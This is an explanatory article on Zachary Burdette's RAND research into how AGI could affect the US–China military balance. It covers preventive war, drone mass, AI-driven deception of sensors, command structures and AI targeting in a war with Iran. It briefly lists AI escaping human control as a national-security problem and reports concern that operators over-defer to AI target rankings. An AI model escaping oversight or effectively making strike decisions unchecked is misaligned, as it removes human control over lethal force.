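# Zachary Burdette on how AGI could shift the US–China military balance

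## What does Zachary Burdette ask about AGI and military power?

Zachary Burdette is a political scientist at RAND, a US nonprofit research organisation. He studies how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could change the military balance between states, mainly the United States and China, and whether competition over AI could lead to war. Since 2025 he has published three works on the subject with a changing group of co-authors. Much of the debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, and the belief that whichever country builds it first will be able to dominate the other.

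Burdette's background is in the study of war. An early Lawfare author page, *Zachary Burdette*, describes Burdette as a master's student at Georgetown University concentrating in military operations and a national security intern at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Burdette later trained in the Security Studies Program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and became an associate political scientist at RAND.

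RAND began its AGI work in December 2023 with an initiative on how the US government should respond if AGI emerges. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd base the initiative on the premise that AI that replaces or outdoes human abilities is "a technically credible possibility", because a government that assumed the opposite would have no ideas ready if it proved wrong. This premise leaves open how likely AGI is or when it might come. The research is now part of RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, which has run hundreds of simulations with officials, executives and academics. RAND pays for the centre out of operating income and philanthropic gifts, and states that donors have no influence over the findings.

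### The three works

In the earliest work, a 2025 working paper titled *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Hiwot Demelash ask whether the pursuit of AGI could tempt a state to attack, either to secure the advantages of AGI for itself or to deny them to a rival. A second version is titled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Also in 2025, Burdette and co-authors published an essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on six ways AI might cause a war.

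The third work, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, turns from the causes of war to how AI would affect the way armed forces fight, and so the kind of force a country should build. Burdette wrote it with Chad Heitzenrater, David Frelinger, Dwight Phillips, Edward Geist, Jacob Heim and Karl Mueller, and RAND released it on 22 January 2026.

Other RAND papers share people and themes with these three. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, on the gains from reaching AGI first, thanks Burdette for feedback. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), who helped write the 2026 report, argue that the United States should concentrate on avoiding disaster during the transition to AGI, whatever course the technology takes. They do not offer a plan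 for winning the race or slowing it.

### What the terms mean

The definition of AGI given above comes from Burdette and Demelash, and it sets a lower bar than the term sometimes suggests, because a system only has to equal people to qualify. Such a system matters militarily because software can run in many copies at once. Mitre, who heads RAND's research division on global and emerging risks, gave the US Senate an example in March 2025 in which a company announces a model equivalent to a million computer programmers, each as capable as the top 1 per cent of human ones. No defence ministry could hire a million programmers that good, even though none of them would have skills beyond human reach.

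The definition also covers only cognitive tasks, which leaves out most of what a military needs, such as missiles, fuel, factories and knowledge of where the enemy's submarines are today. AGI might help a state get all of these faster, but much of the disagreement over AGI and military power is about how long that would still take.

A *first-mover advantage* is the benefit a state gains by reaching a technology before its rivals. It can be small or brief. For example, if one navy acquires software that halves the time needed to find a submarine, and its rival acquires the same software a year later, the first navy has a first-mover advantage for that year, though it may not change the outcome of any battle.

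A *decisive military advantage* is a lead large enough for a country to defeat or coerce a rival, including a nuclear-armed one, while keeping its own losses acceptable. This standard is very hard for the United States or China to meet against the other because both have nuclear weapons. One could sink the other's fleet and destroy its air force and still fall short if the loser could retaliate by destroying the winner's cities. So evidence that AI makes an army much better at fighting does not by itself show that it can provide a decisive advantage.

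A *preventive attack* aims to stop a future shift in power, whereas a state launches a pre-emptive attack because it believes the enemy is about to strike. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive, since Iraq had no bomb and no attack was under way. The usual example of pre-emption is Israel's strike on the Egyptian air force in June 1967, after Egyptian troops had massed in Sinai. An attack on a rival's data centres to keep it from completing AGI would be preventive.

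Burdette and Demelash cite James Fearon's 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War", which explains why a state might fight over a danger that does not yet exist. A rising state can offer its neighbour generous terms today, but nothing will oblige it to honour them once it has grown stronger, and the neighbour knows this. If the neighbour expects a large shift in power, it may prefer a costly war now to bargaining from weakness later, even when both sides would have been better off with a settlement that held. AGI fits this pattern unusually well in theory, because people who believe in it expect the shift to be both very large and very fast.

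A RAND abstract posted in Argentina under the title *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* raises two questions about this belief. It asks what a state will do when its competitor seems about to win the race, and what a state will do when it has won and others begin to challenge its lead.

### The wonder-weapon claim

Burdette's work helps to examine a claim that Mitre (2025) set out in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, his testimony to the cybersecurity subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee on 25 March 2025. The first of the five problems is that AGI might bring a large first-mover advantage through the sudden appearance of a "decisive wonder weapon". Mitre's example is a capability so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in an enemy's cyber defences that it allows "a splendid first cyber strike".

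The phrase adapts the Cold War term "splendid first strike", a surprise nuclear attack so complete that the victim had nothing left to retaliate with. Applied to computers, it suggests an intrusion that shuts down an enemy's communications, air defences and perhaps its nuclear command before anyone can respond. Another candidate besides cyber attack could be a system that planned campaigns so much better than any human staff that the other side lost whatever it did.

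Mitre told the senators that this might happen and that the government should investigate it, and advised looking for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon" by letting military operators experiment with the technology. That caution is reasonable because the claim depends on several steps, any of which could fail. One state must get AGI well ahead of the other. The AGI must then produce a usable weapon before the rival catches up or adapts. The weapon must work the first time, against systems its owner could never fully test it on. And the damage must be severe enough to remove the threat of nuclear retaliation, since otherwise the attacker gains only a strong advantage at the start of a war.

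In Mitre's example, the million programmers belong to a company, which announces them publicly. Mitre told the senators that one difficulty with this technology is that governments aren't developing it. A company's lead becomes a national lead only when the state has access to the model and to the computers and secure networks needed to run it. A public announcement would also reach Beijing and Washington on the same day, removing some of the surprise that a wonder weapon depends on.

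The second of Mitre's problems is slower and broader, and doesn't require a single invention that decides a war. As the United States, its allies and its rivals adopt AGI on a large scale, it could upset military balances by changing what Mitre calls the "building blocks of military competition", such as hiders against finders or precision against mass. (Mass here means strength that comes more from the number of weapons than from the quality of each.) The fifth problem is that the race itself could become a source of conflict. Burdette's publications match this list quite closely: the 2026 report examines the building blocks, while the two pieces from 2025 deal with the danger of war. The remaining two problems, AI that helps amateurs make dangerous weapons and AI that escapes human control, have less to do with the balance between two armed forces.

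### Four competitions

Burdette and co-authors ask how AI will change war. They divide warfare into four contests that existed long before AI, estimate how AI would affect each, and then combine the results. The question is too large to answer all at once, and people who try tend to generalise from whichever technology impresses them most.

In the contest between quantity and quality, a country can spend its budget on a few very capable weapons, such as aircraft, or on many mediocre ones. The United States has preferred the few for decades. In the contest between hiding and finding, one side uses sensors and analysts to search for targets, and the other protects them with camouflage, movement and decoys. The contest over command is about whether a headquarters that sees the whole theatre makes the decisions, or the units at the front that see what is in front of them. In the last of the four,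 cyber attackers look for flaws in software, and defenders try to remove the flaws or contain the damage.

The scheme is useful because AI helps both sides of every contest. A model with the skill behind Mitre's cyber strike can find an unknown flaw in an enemy's network, but it can also find flaws in its own side's code before anyone installs it. AI's skill at finding flaws therefore doesn't determine whether attackers or defenders come out ahead. That depends on which of them gains more, and on what limits each of them once skilled labour is no longer scarce. The same applies to finding targets, where one side can use software to pick out a tank in a satellite image and the other can use it to work out where to put dummy tanks.

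ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes the report as a study of what happens when AI removes human brainpower as a bottleneck in war. This framing is helpful because several of the report's conclusions follow from which constraints remain. If thinking becomes plentiful, other constraints matter more, such as the price of an airframe or the information a commander doesn't have.

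The contests also affect one another, and for that reason the last step is to recombine them. A large force of cheap drones is worth more if the enemy cannot tell the drones from decoys. It is worth less if the enemy can break into the network that directs it, unless the drones and their crews on the ground can carry on without orders. Burdette and co-authors end up with a recommendation that has one element for each contest. In their words, the US military should look for uses of AI that "leverage mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". (Mission command is the practice by which senior leaders set the aim and local units decide how to achieve it.)

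The report is presented as a preliminary assessment, meant to set the terms for a more systematic debate. One benefit of its method is that anyone who predicts a revolution must say where in the fighting it would occur. But the four contests do not cover everything that would matter greatly in a war between the United States and China. Industrial production and the nuclear balance, for instance, have no contest of their own. A framework built from long-standing contests may also be poorly suited to spotting something unprecedented, such as the wonder weapon some people expect.

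### Peers, and the case of a monopoly

The 2026 report's main assumption is that the opponents are peers and neither has a monopoly on advanced AI, so both can build AI-enabled weapons and countermeasures. This is a sensible starting point for a study of the United States and China, and it makes the recommendations practical. If both have the technology, the advantage goes to whichever military reorganises itself better around it, which ScienceBlog reports as the study's conclusion.

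The assumption also limits what the report can prove. The wonder-weapon claim is about a state with AGI facing one without it. Because the report assumes both sides have AI, it can show that defenders with comparable systems would have good countermeasures, but not what would happen to defenders without them. Someone who expects a long American or Chinese monopoly on AGI could accept every finding about the four contests and still believe the monopoly would give that country a decisive advantage.

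The 2025 paper examines the monopoly case from the political side. Burdette and Demelash ask whether states would go to war over AGI if the "technology futurists" are right that it will radically alter the balance of power. They work through three scenarios and judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, with an attack to preserve a monopoly more likely than an attack to prevent one.

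In this setting, leaders' beliefs about AGI can matter as much as its actual capabilities, because they would have to decide on a preventive attack before anyone had seen the weapon work. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, discusses the paper in the newsletter *Import AI 430*. Clark (2025) answers the question of whether the race makes war more likely with "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". Clark sees a dilemma for those who advise governments. Officials who fully understand what AGI might do could become more willing to attack over it, but the alternative is to tell them little and hope that AGI brings stability when it arrives. Clark notes that most people would call it crazy to keep officials uninformed, but does not think that settles the matter.

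## Would AI favour larger forces, and could they still hide?

Burdette and co-authors argue that AI strengthens the case for fielding many cheap weapons, and that forces could still hide from an enemy that uses AI to search for them. Their position is close to the opposite of the view, held by people who expect a wonder weapon, that the country with the single best system will win.

### Why cheap weapons have become more useful

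For most of the twentieth century, armed forces had to choose between firing thousands of cheap shells, most of which would miss, and firing a few expensive guided missiles that would hit. The political scientist Michael Horowitz coined the term "precise mass" for weapons that avoid this trade-off, such as cheap one-way attack drones with the kind of accuracy that only cruise missiles used to offer. ScienceBlog reports that Burdette and his co-authors combine this idea with "affordable mass", the prospect of uncrewed aircraft cheap enough to buy in large numbers.

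The war in Ukraine gives some idea of how much guidance software can add. Steckler's Carnegie Endowment study, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), describes a Ukrainian company that supplies AI guidance modules at $300 per drone, and cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. If a $1,000 drone gets through 15 per cent of the time, each arrival costs about $6,700. Adding a $300 module and raising the success rate to 75 per cent cuts that to about $1,700. However, a drone that reaches its target may not destroy it, and Steckler notes that the precision of these strikes remains low.

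For larger aircraft, most of the saving comes from removing the pilot. An uncrewed fighter needs no ejection seat, life support or cockpit, so it can be smaller and lighter. It also avoids the need to train a fighter pilot, which takes three to four years and costs about $11 million, according to figures that Live in the Future attributes to the US Government Accountability Office. Crewed aircraft have to fly constantly in peacetime to keep their pilots in practice, but an air force could store uncrewed ones for years and test them occasionally, as it does with missiles. Commanders can also send uncrewed aircraft on missions where many will be lost.

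These savings depend on software that can do the pilot's job, which the cheap drones now in use don't have. Steckler found that every uncrewed system in Ukraine still needs at least one human pilot and often a whole crew. The best object-detection models that fit on a drone perform roughly 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions, and the more reliable navigation methods need several kinds of sensor, which add weight and use power. Autonomy therefore tends to make an aircraft more expensive to build, even though it lowers the cost of operating it.

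### The Lanchester square law

To estimate how far numbers can make up for quality, Burdette and co-authors use the Lanchester square law, a model of attrition from the First World War era. In this model, every unit can fire at any enemy unit, so each side loses units at a rate equal to the number of enemy units times the lethality of each. It follows that a force's fighting strength is its lethality per unit times the square of its numbers.

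Each additional aircraft helps in two ways, by adding a shooter and by giving the enemy another target to deal with, while greater lethality helps in only one.

In 1945, Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, had a lethality advantage of roughly 9 to 1 over the American propeller-driven P-51D Mustang. Under the square law, three times as many Mustangs are enough to cancel this advantage, because 3² = 9. If 300 jets fight 900 Mustangs, the jets shoot down three aircraft for each one they lose, but they have only a third as many to lose, so both forces shrink at the same percentage rate. In the actual war, Allied pilots also often attacked Me 262s during take-off and landing.

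ScienceBlog gives a modern example in which 300 superior autonomous fighters face 950 cheaper ones. If the lethality ratio is again 9 to 1, the smaller force has a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the larger one has 950² = 902,500. The larger force wins with about 304 aircraft left, the square root of the difference, after losing 646 to destroy 300. ScienceBlog describes the superior fighter as killing nine enemies for every one lost, but in this model that rate applies only when the two sides are equal in number. Over this whole battle, the superior force destroys slightly more than two aircraft for each one it loses.

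A side that wins this way must be able to afford it. Burdette and co-authors estimate that a J-20, China's crewed stealth fighter, costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter resembling the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an experimental American drone. At that ratio, the winning force of 950 robotic fighters would cost about as much as 202 J-20s, or about a third less than a force of 300 J-20s. In the past, the side that relied on numbers usually had to spend more in total, because its aircraft were not cheap enough to make up for how many it needed. If both sides spend the same amount and one gets 4.7 times as many aircraft, the other needs a lethality advantage of about 22 to 1 (4.7²) to break even.

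American prices leave less room. In CSIS's *Updating Augustine’s Law*, Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cite an official estimate of $25–30 million for each Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the uncrewed fighter that the US Air Force is developing. To overcome a 9-to-1 disadvantage on an equal budget, the cheaper aircraft must cost no more than a third as much as the better one. An F-35 costs about $80 million by ScienceBlog's figure, which is 3.2 times the lower estimate but only 2.7 times the higher one. (Allen and Goldston put the F-35's average cost in 2016 at $140 million, which would make the uncrewed aircraft look better.)

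The projected cost of a "low-cost" autonomous fighter also grew about tenfold in eight years, from a target of $3 million per aircraft for a direct ancestor of the programme. Allen and Goldston worry that the Pentagon will keep adding performance until the aircraft is no longer cheap. The production contracts of June 2026 were somewhat reassuring, since Live in the Future reports a price below $25 million per aircraft.

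### Range, bases and how many aircraft can fight

A force of 950 aircraft needs 900 to break even against 300 superior fighters, so it loses if more than 50 fail to reach the battle. The table shows results for the same 9-to-1 lethality ratio under different conditions.

| How the 950 cheaper aircraft fight | Outcome |
|---|---|
| All 950 engage at once | About 304 cheaper aircraft survive |
| Only 800 reach the battle | About 137 superior aircraft survive |
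| They arrive in two waves of 475 | About 200 superior aircraft survive |
| They fight only one-on-one duels | About 194 superior aircraft survive |

Distance makes it hard for the United States to bring all its forces into battle at once. In a war over Taiwan, Chinese aircraft could fly from many bases on the mainland, while American ones would depend on aircraft carriers and a small number of airfields in Japan, Guam and elsewhere in the Pacific. A critique of the Air Force programme in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, describes the uncrewed fighters as too immature and too expensive to buy in the numbers needed. To better address the problems of range and numbers, it recommends a vehicle that launches from a larger aircraft in flight and fires its own missiles. Analysts cited by Asia Times expect uncrewed fighters to operate without runways. That would ease the shortage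 of bases, but crews would still have to get fuel, weapons and spare parts to scattered sites under attack.

The last row of the table follows Lanchester's linear law, under which a force's strength rises only in proportion to its numbers because extra aircraft have to wait their turn to fight. Real air combat falls somewhere between the two laws. To get the full benefit of numbers, the cheaper aircraft must share the enemy's location and divide up the targets. Otherwise a dozen may chase one jet while others find nothing to shoot at. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises the US military to assume that most future operations will take place with poor connectivity or none. A swarm that needs constant communication would then lose much of its advantage.

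The 9-to-1 ratio is also an assumption. Burdette and co-authors suggest that the Me 262's advantage is probably about as large as either side could get against a sophisticated opponent. But a stealth aircraft gains mostly by being hard to shoot at, and if the cheaper aircraft cannot detect it, the ratio could be much higher. The Mitchell Institute (2020), an American airpower think tank, supports buying low-cost drones in significant numbers, but to complement stealth fighters rather than replace them. It expects the drones to be most useful for missions such as jamming and surveillance because they carry modest payloads. The Air Force has adopted a similar mixture. It wants thousands of uncrewed fighters, as CSIS's *The Department of Defense’s Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* explains, but plans for pilots in crewed jets to command them.

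The case for larger forces is stronger in a long war. Layton (2026), in *The New Heterogenous Air Force Model*, argues that factories build crewed combat aircraft too slowly to replace losses before a great-power war is decided. A country that can replace its drones every month could lose several early battles and still keep fighting.

### Which country could build the larger force?

Burdette and co-authors recommend that the United States pursue mass, but China may be better placed to do so. China can already field more combat aircraft than the US Air Force, according to the War on the Rocks critique. It also dominates the market for small drones. American Affairs puts the Chinese manufacturer DJI's share of the world's commercial sales at 70 per cent. The same article, written earlier in the war in Ukraine, reports that Ukraine was losing at least ten thousand drones a month. In August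 2026, Steckler wrote that Russia and Ukraine each produced millions of uncrewed systems a year.

The United States cannot simply copy this. Steckler found that mass-producing autonomous drones would require a huge expansion of manufacturing and substitutes for Chinese components, and those substitutes do not yet exist. In a war with China, the United States would be fighting the country that supplies the current components.

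DJI's market share overstates how much its quadcopters would matter in a war over Taiwan, because they cannot fly across the Taiwan Strait with a useful weapon. Aircraft that can do so need a jet or piston engine, a larger airframe and better navigation, and a camera-drone factory cannot easily switch to making them. China is working on such aircraft. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026) describes a military parade in September 2025 that included autonomous jets meant to fly with piloted ones. The parade showed what China has designed, but not how many of these jets it can build or how well its officers would use them.

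The evidence about American performance is better, and it is discouraging. In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field several thousand expendable autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. Officials told Steckler that bureaucracy was a major cause. Replicator had no budget line, so it depended on money from the armed services, which insisted on their usual contracts. A committee from the services chose the aircraft, and two offices then managed the Switchblade purchase, one for the aircraft and one for its munition.

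Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, puts as much weight on culture. From 2014 the Army paired Apache helicopters with Shadow drones, mainly to help the helicopter pilots see more. Some units found the drones so unhelpful that they left them behind when they deployed, but the Army kept the programme until 2025. In 2016 the general in charge of the Army's aviation centre opposed a larger drone fleet because "you start taking away from manned platforms". If the budget is fixed, a larger drone fleet does require spending less on manned aircraft. An Army War College article, *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, recommends that the services compare weapons by cost per effect, which would at least make it harder to defend an expensive aircraft on performance alone.

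The Pentagon has started to reform by putting each group of related weapons under a single executive and abolishing its slow process for approving requirements, though it has also lost about 8 per cent of its civilian workforce. Steckler expects a major war with China to remove most of the political and bureaucratic barriers, but by then it may be too late to build the factories, rewrite doctrine and retrain the force. Probably the biggest practical problem with the case for mass is that the United States would need to make the change in peacetime, when it is under the least pressure to do so.

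### Hiding from an enemy that uses AI

A large force is of little use if the enemy can find and destroy it on the ground. AI has made one part of finding targets much faster. An official told a journalist that image-recognition software in Maven, the US military's targeting system, raised the number of targets analysts could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude models raised it to 5,000. Steckler, who cites these figures, also reports that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran. That is about 340 a day, far fewer than the 5,000 that analysts could reportedly process, and Iran did not have comparable AI to help it hide.

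Burdette and co-authors argue that a peer would have such help from what they call a fog-of-war machine, an AI system that coordinates decoys, false signals and movement to confuse an enemy's sensors and analysts. If an army wanted to move missile launchers, the software could schedule the move for a gap between satellite passes, send decoys along other roads, and generate radio traffic for a headquarters that doesn't exist. It could also let the enemy see a few real launchers to make the decoys near them more convincing. Armies have used all these tricks before, but their greatest successes often depended on a few talented amateurs. AI could make deception routine throughout a war.

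Faster analysis may not defeat decoys. A sensor might recognise 90 per cent of real launchers but mistake 10 per cent of decoys for real ones. If 50 launchers were hidden among 4,500 decoys, it would report 45 launchers and 450 decoys as real, so only one report in eleven would be correct. A faster computer would produce the same list sooner. The attacker would still have to use eleven missiles for every launcher it hit, or look again with a better sensor.

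Looking again with a different kind of sensor can work very well. If the second sensor has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, the number of decoys that fool both falls to 45, against about 40 real launchers. The defender then needs decoys that give off the right heat as well as having the right shape and radar reflection, and these cost more. An earlier RAND study found that adversarial attacks, which exploit flaws in image-recognition software to hide an object, pose less danger to US military systems than academic research implies. They are difficult to carry out in the field, and combining different types of sensor weakens them further. But the study also concluded that simpler deception is often cheaper and more effective.

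Both sides in Ukraine use those simpler methods, including inflatable and plywood weapons, fake bunkers, smokescreens and cloaks that mask body heat. In a US experiment, Marines got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. Steckler reports that China is training soldiers in "counter-AI warfare", which includes corrupting an enemy's data. These examples show that cheap deception can still work against drones and image recognition. They don't show that an automated fog-of-war machine would work as Burdette and co-authors hope, because no army is known to have used such a system on a large scale.

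Successful deception may also harm civilians. If false signals lead an attacker to bomb a civilian building, it is unclear who is responsible under the law of armed conflict. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) raises this question about fog-of-war machines in particular.

### What NP-hardness does and does not imply

Burdette and co-authors also make a mathematical argument that favours the hider. To build a picture of the battlefield, an army has to combine reports from many sensors and work out which of them refer to the same object. They point out that this task, called information fusion, is NP-hard, so no amount of computing power guarantees an answer in time. Co-author Edward Geist had connected deception with the difficulty of fusion in a 2019 War on the Rocks article with Marjory Blumenthal.

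NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows as some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems a computer can also solve quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe P and NP are different. If they are right, no algorithm can quickly find the exact answer to every case of an NP-hard problem.

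Suppose a radar and a satellite each detect the same 20 vehicles. There are about 2.4 billion billion ways to pair the two lists, but a standard algorithm finds the best pairing almost instantly. If a drone camera adds a third list, the general problem of matching all three is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. A good program will probably still manage with 20 vehicles, and an army only needs a good enough match for the case it faces.

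The computer scientist Lance Fortnow makes the general point in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that even if P and NP are different, existing solvers and neural networks may "work just fine on the problems we actually care about". Factories, airlines and chip designers solve NP-hard problems every day, often approximately.

Unlike an airline timetable, an enemy can try to create difficult cases on purpose. But planning a deception can be just as hard as seeing through one. *Deception through Half-Truths* analyses an adversary who hides information from an unsuspecting decision-maker. In theory the adversary can make that person's decisions arbitrarily bad, but finding the best deception is NP-hard even to approximate, though a computer can find it quickly in some special cases. So hardness alone favours neither the hider nor the finder, and either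 can often do well with an imperfect plan.

A mathematical result from October 2026 weakens the argument a little further. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that any algorithm for 3-SAT, the standard NP-hard problem of finding values that make a logical formula true, needs exponential time, at least 2^(cn) for n variables and some constant c greater than zero. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, roughly as n × log log n ÷ √(log n). People can no longer assume that an NP-hard problem must take exponential time.

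This does not make sensor fusion easy. P versus NP is still open, and the new algorithm applies to 3-SAT and its close relatives but not to every problem in NP. For example, it does not improve on existing methods for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The improvement is also tiny at realistic sizes. If one ignores constants and uses base-2 logarithms, the exponent falls to half of n only when n reaches 2^256, a 78-digit number. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the solvers engineers already use.

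The better argument for the hider is that no algorithm can supply missing data. If a launcher drives into one of two identical tunnels while out of range of every sensor, every observation fits both possibilities. Even an AI far more intelligent than any person would still put the chance at 50 per cent for each tunnel, whether or not P equals NP.

A finder can respond by watching both tunnels. Cheap drones and satellites make that easier, so affordable mass gives one side more decoys to hide among and the other side more sensors. The balance will depend largely on whether another convincing decoy costs less than the extra sensors needed to expose it, which will vary by target. Small drone units and mobile launchers have a good chance of staying hidden. Hiding would be harder for the runways on Guam, which cannot move, and for a Chinese invasion fleet, which would have to cross at least 130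 kilometres of open water.

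## Would AI centralise command, and would it help cyber attackers or defenders?

Burdette and co-authors expect mission command, which combines central aims with local decisions, to survive the spread of AI. They disagree with two opposite predictions about how AI will change decisions to attack. Some people expect a single headquarters to run the whole war, because software could read every sensor report and send orders to every unit, which no human staff could do. Others expect drones and small units to decide for themselves, because each could carry software as capable as a general's staff.

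### What headquarters and front-line units know

As ScienceBlog reports, they reason that a lack of information limits commanders more than a lack of brainpower. Staff at headquarters know how many missiles remain in the theatre, where other units will attack tomorrow and which targets the president has ruled out. A company commander near the front knows that a bridge has collapsed and that an enemy radar went quiet ten minutes ago. A more intelligent AI at headquarters still couldn't take the collapsed bridge into account until someone reported it, and better software at the front wouldn't reveal which targets the president had ruled out.

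With perfect communications, headquarters and units in the field could tell each other what they know, so the argument depends on how well the links work in a war. An enemy can jam radios or use their signals to locate whoever is transmitting. Suppose an enemy missile launcher stops for ten minutes. A nearby unit could hit it in three, but if the unit asks headquarters first, it has to wait eight more minutes for a working link. The launcher escapes even if the AI at headquarters decides instantly. But if the unit attacks without asking, it may use up a missile that headquarters was saving for a more dangerous target.

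When communications links are weak, AI could let headquarters learn more from the same amount of radio traffic. *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) proposes using AI to condense reports from the field and distil the guidance sent back. But summaries leave things out, and the software may omit details that turn out to matter, so AI would probably narrow the information gap between headquarters and the field without closing it.

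### Maven in the war with Iran

Operation Epic Fury, the American air campaign against Iran in 2026, is some evidence for centralisation. The Maven system combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other sources into a "common operating picture", according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026) reports that military users used 20 billion tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) a day. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

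The pace of strikes soon fell. US forces had hit just over 2,000 targets, half of them on the first day, by the time Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* appeared on 5 March 2026. Planners had probably known many of the first targets for years. People also still made the final decision, at least formally. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a procedure in which a user orders the strike after an aircraft or other weapon has been selected.

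The campaign was an easy test for a central headquarters because Iran could not threaten American command networks as China could. More than 2,000 of America's 13,000 targets were command-and-control sites. China would presumably go after American headquarters with similar determination, and a headquarters that directed everything would be the best target.

The White House claimed that every target in the campaign was legitimate, but news organisations documented the destruction of civilian facilities, and critics blamed overreliance on AI. Nobody has proved that AI caused these errors, but the charge is worth taking seriously because, according to Kane and Chaudhry, precise coordinates and ranked lists can make operators too willing to defer to a machine. The Pentagon now requires its forces to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release, which leaves little time to learn how each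 one fails. If operators approve whatever the software ranks first, it effectively makes the command decisions, regardless of the formal rules.

### The Nellis experiment

In 2025 the US Air Force compared people and software at planning. Seven teams, six from industry, tested AI tools with American, Canadian and British operators at a unit of Nellis Air Force Base. The task was to produce courses of action, such as a route for a bomber and the refuelling, jamming and other support it would need. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the tools took less than a minute and that 97 per cent of the best tools' plans were viable. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable.

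This compares the best software with typical human performance. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, point out that the 97 per cent figure belongs to one vendor, which had cleaned the spreadsheets and translated the written material before the software processed them. The organisers couldn't fully simulate weather, so people added events such as airfield closures by hand. One operator described some of the results as "about 80% solutions" that gave planners a good start.

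The data preparation is the most important of these limits for the argument about command. Someone had already collected the facts in one place, so Nellis barely tested how AI plans when information is missing. It is good evidence that AI can plan roughly twenty times faster than people once it has the facts, but a headquarters under attack may not have them.

The software itself may also have weaknesses. Military Strategy Magazine describes experiments by the US Army War College with staff officers from Army Northern Command, in which language models could not calculate reliably, reason properly about geography or retain information over long periods. Better models, or models connected to calculators and map databases, may overcome these problems, but they would still be limited by how quickly information arrives from the front.

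Richards and Arrington would use AI to shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information, and keep most of the people who coordinate it and answer for the results. A smaller headquarters is easier to move and gives off fewer signals. But it has fewer people to take over if a network link fails or a section chief is lost, so cutting too many staff could make it more fragile.

### Would an army with humans in the loop lose?

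James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, thinks today's form of mission command will be too slow. In *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), he argues that any country that keeps humans "in the loop", approving each action, or "on the loop", supervising and able to intervene, will lose to one that doesn't. He expects AGI to fight the decisive early battles with millions of drones, making decisions in microseconds, so a side that waited for a human would lose its forces in the meantime.

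Some decisions do have to be that fast, such as when a ship defending itself against a missile may have only seconds. But drones and ships take time to move. A drone flying at 200 kilometres an hour needs 39 minutes to cross the narrowest part of the Taiwan Strait, and moving forces from another region can take days. A commander who spends two minutes deciding whether to move them loses very little. Lacey's argument is therefore strong for air defence and cyber operations but much weaker for the decisions that generals usually make.

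Lacey's imagined army also looks much like mission command. Human officers write a statement of the commander's intent, perhaps tens of thousands of pages long, and AI agents at several levels carry it out. Some agents travel with the drone swarms in case communications fail. If a swarm of 10,000 drones loses 1,000 at its first target, a tactical agent can reassign some of the rest, while a higher-level agent can bring in drones from elsewhere. Lacey keeps the division of labour because his machines face the same information gap as the people they replace. A related proposal in War on the Rocks is that commanders learn to trust such agents by watching how they perform when cut off from control.

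### How the PLA expects AI to change command

The Chinese Communist Party wants to keep political control of the military through centralised command, as Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future…*. But some researchers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) want mission command because they expect battlefield data to overwhelm senior officers. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues expect the PLA to adopt mission command unevenly. In one of their scenarios, senior leaders endorse it but mid-level commanders don't trust their subordinates. Some units then perform well, while others exceed their authority and make a crisis harder to control.

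The PLA also worries about its officers, and uses the phrase "five incapables" for those who struggle to assess a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make their own decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. Mission command requires all five skills. *China's AI Arsenal* raises the possibility that the PLA will use AI to substitute for inexperienced officers, and notes that China's leaders don't trust the existing chain of command.

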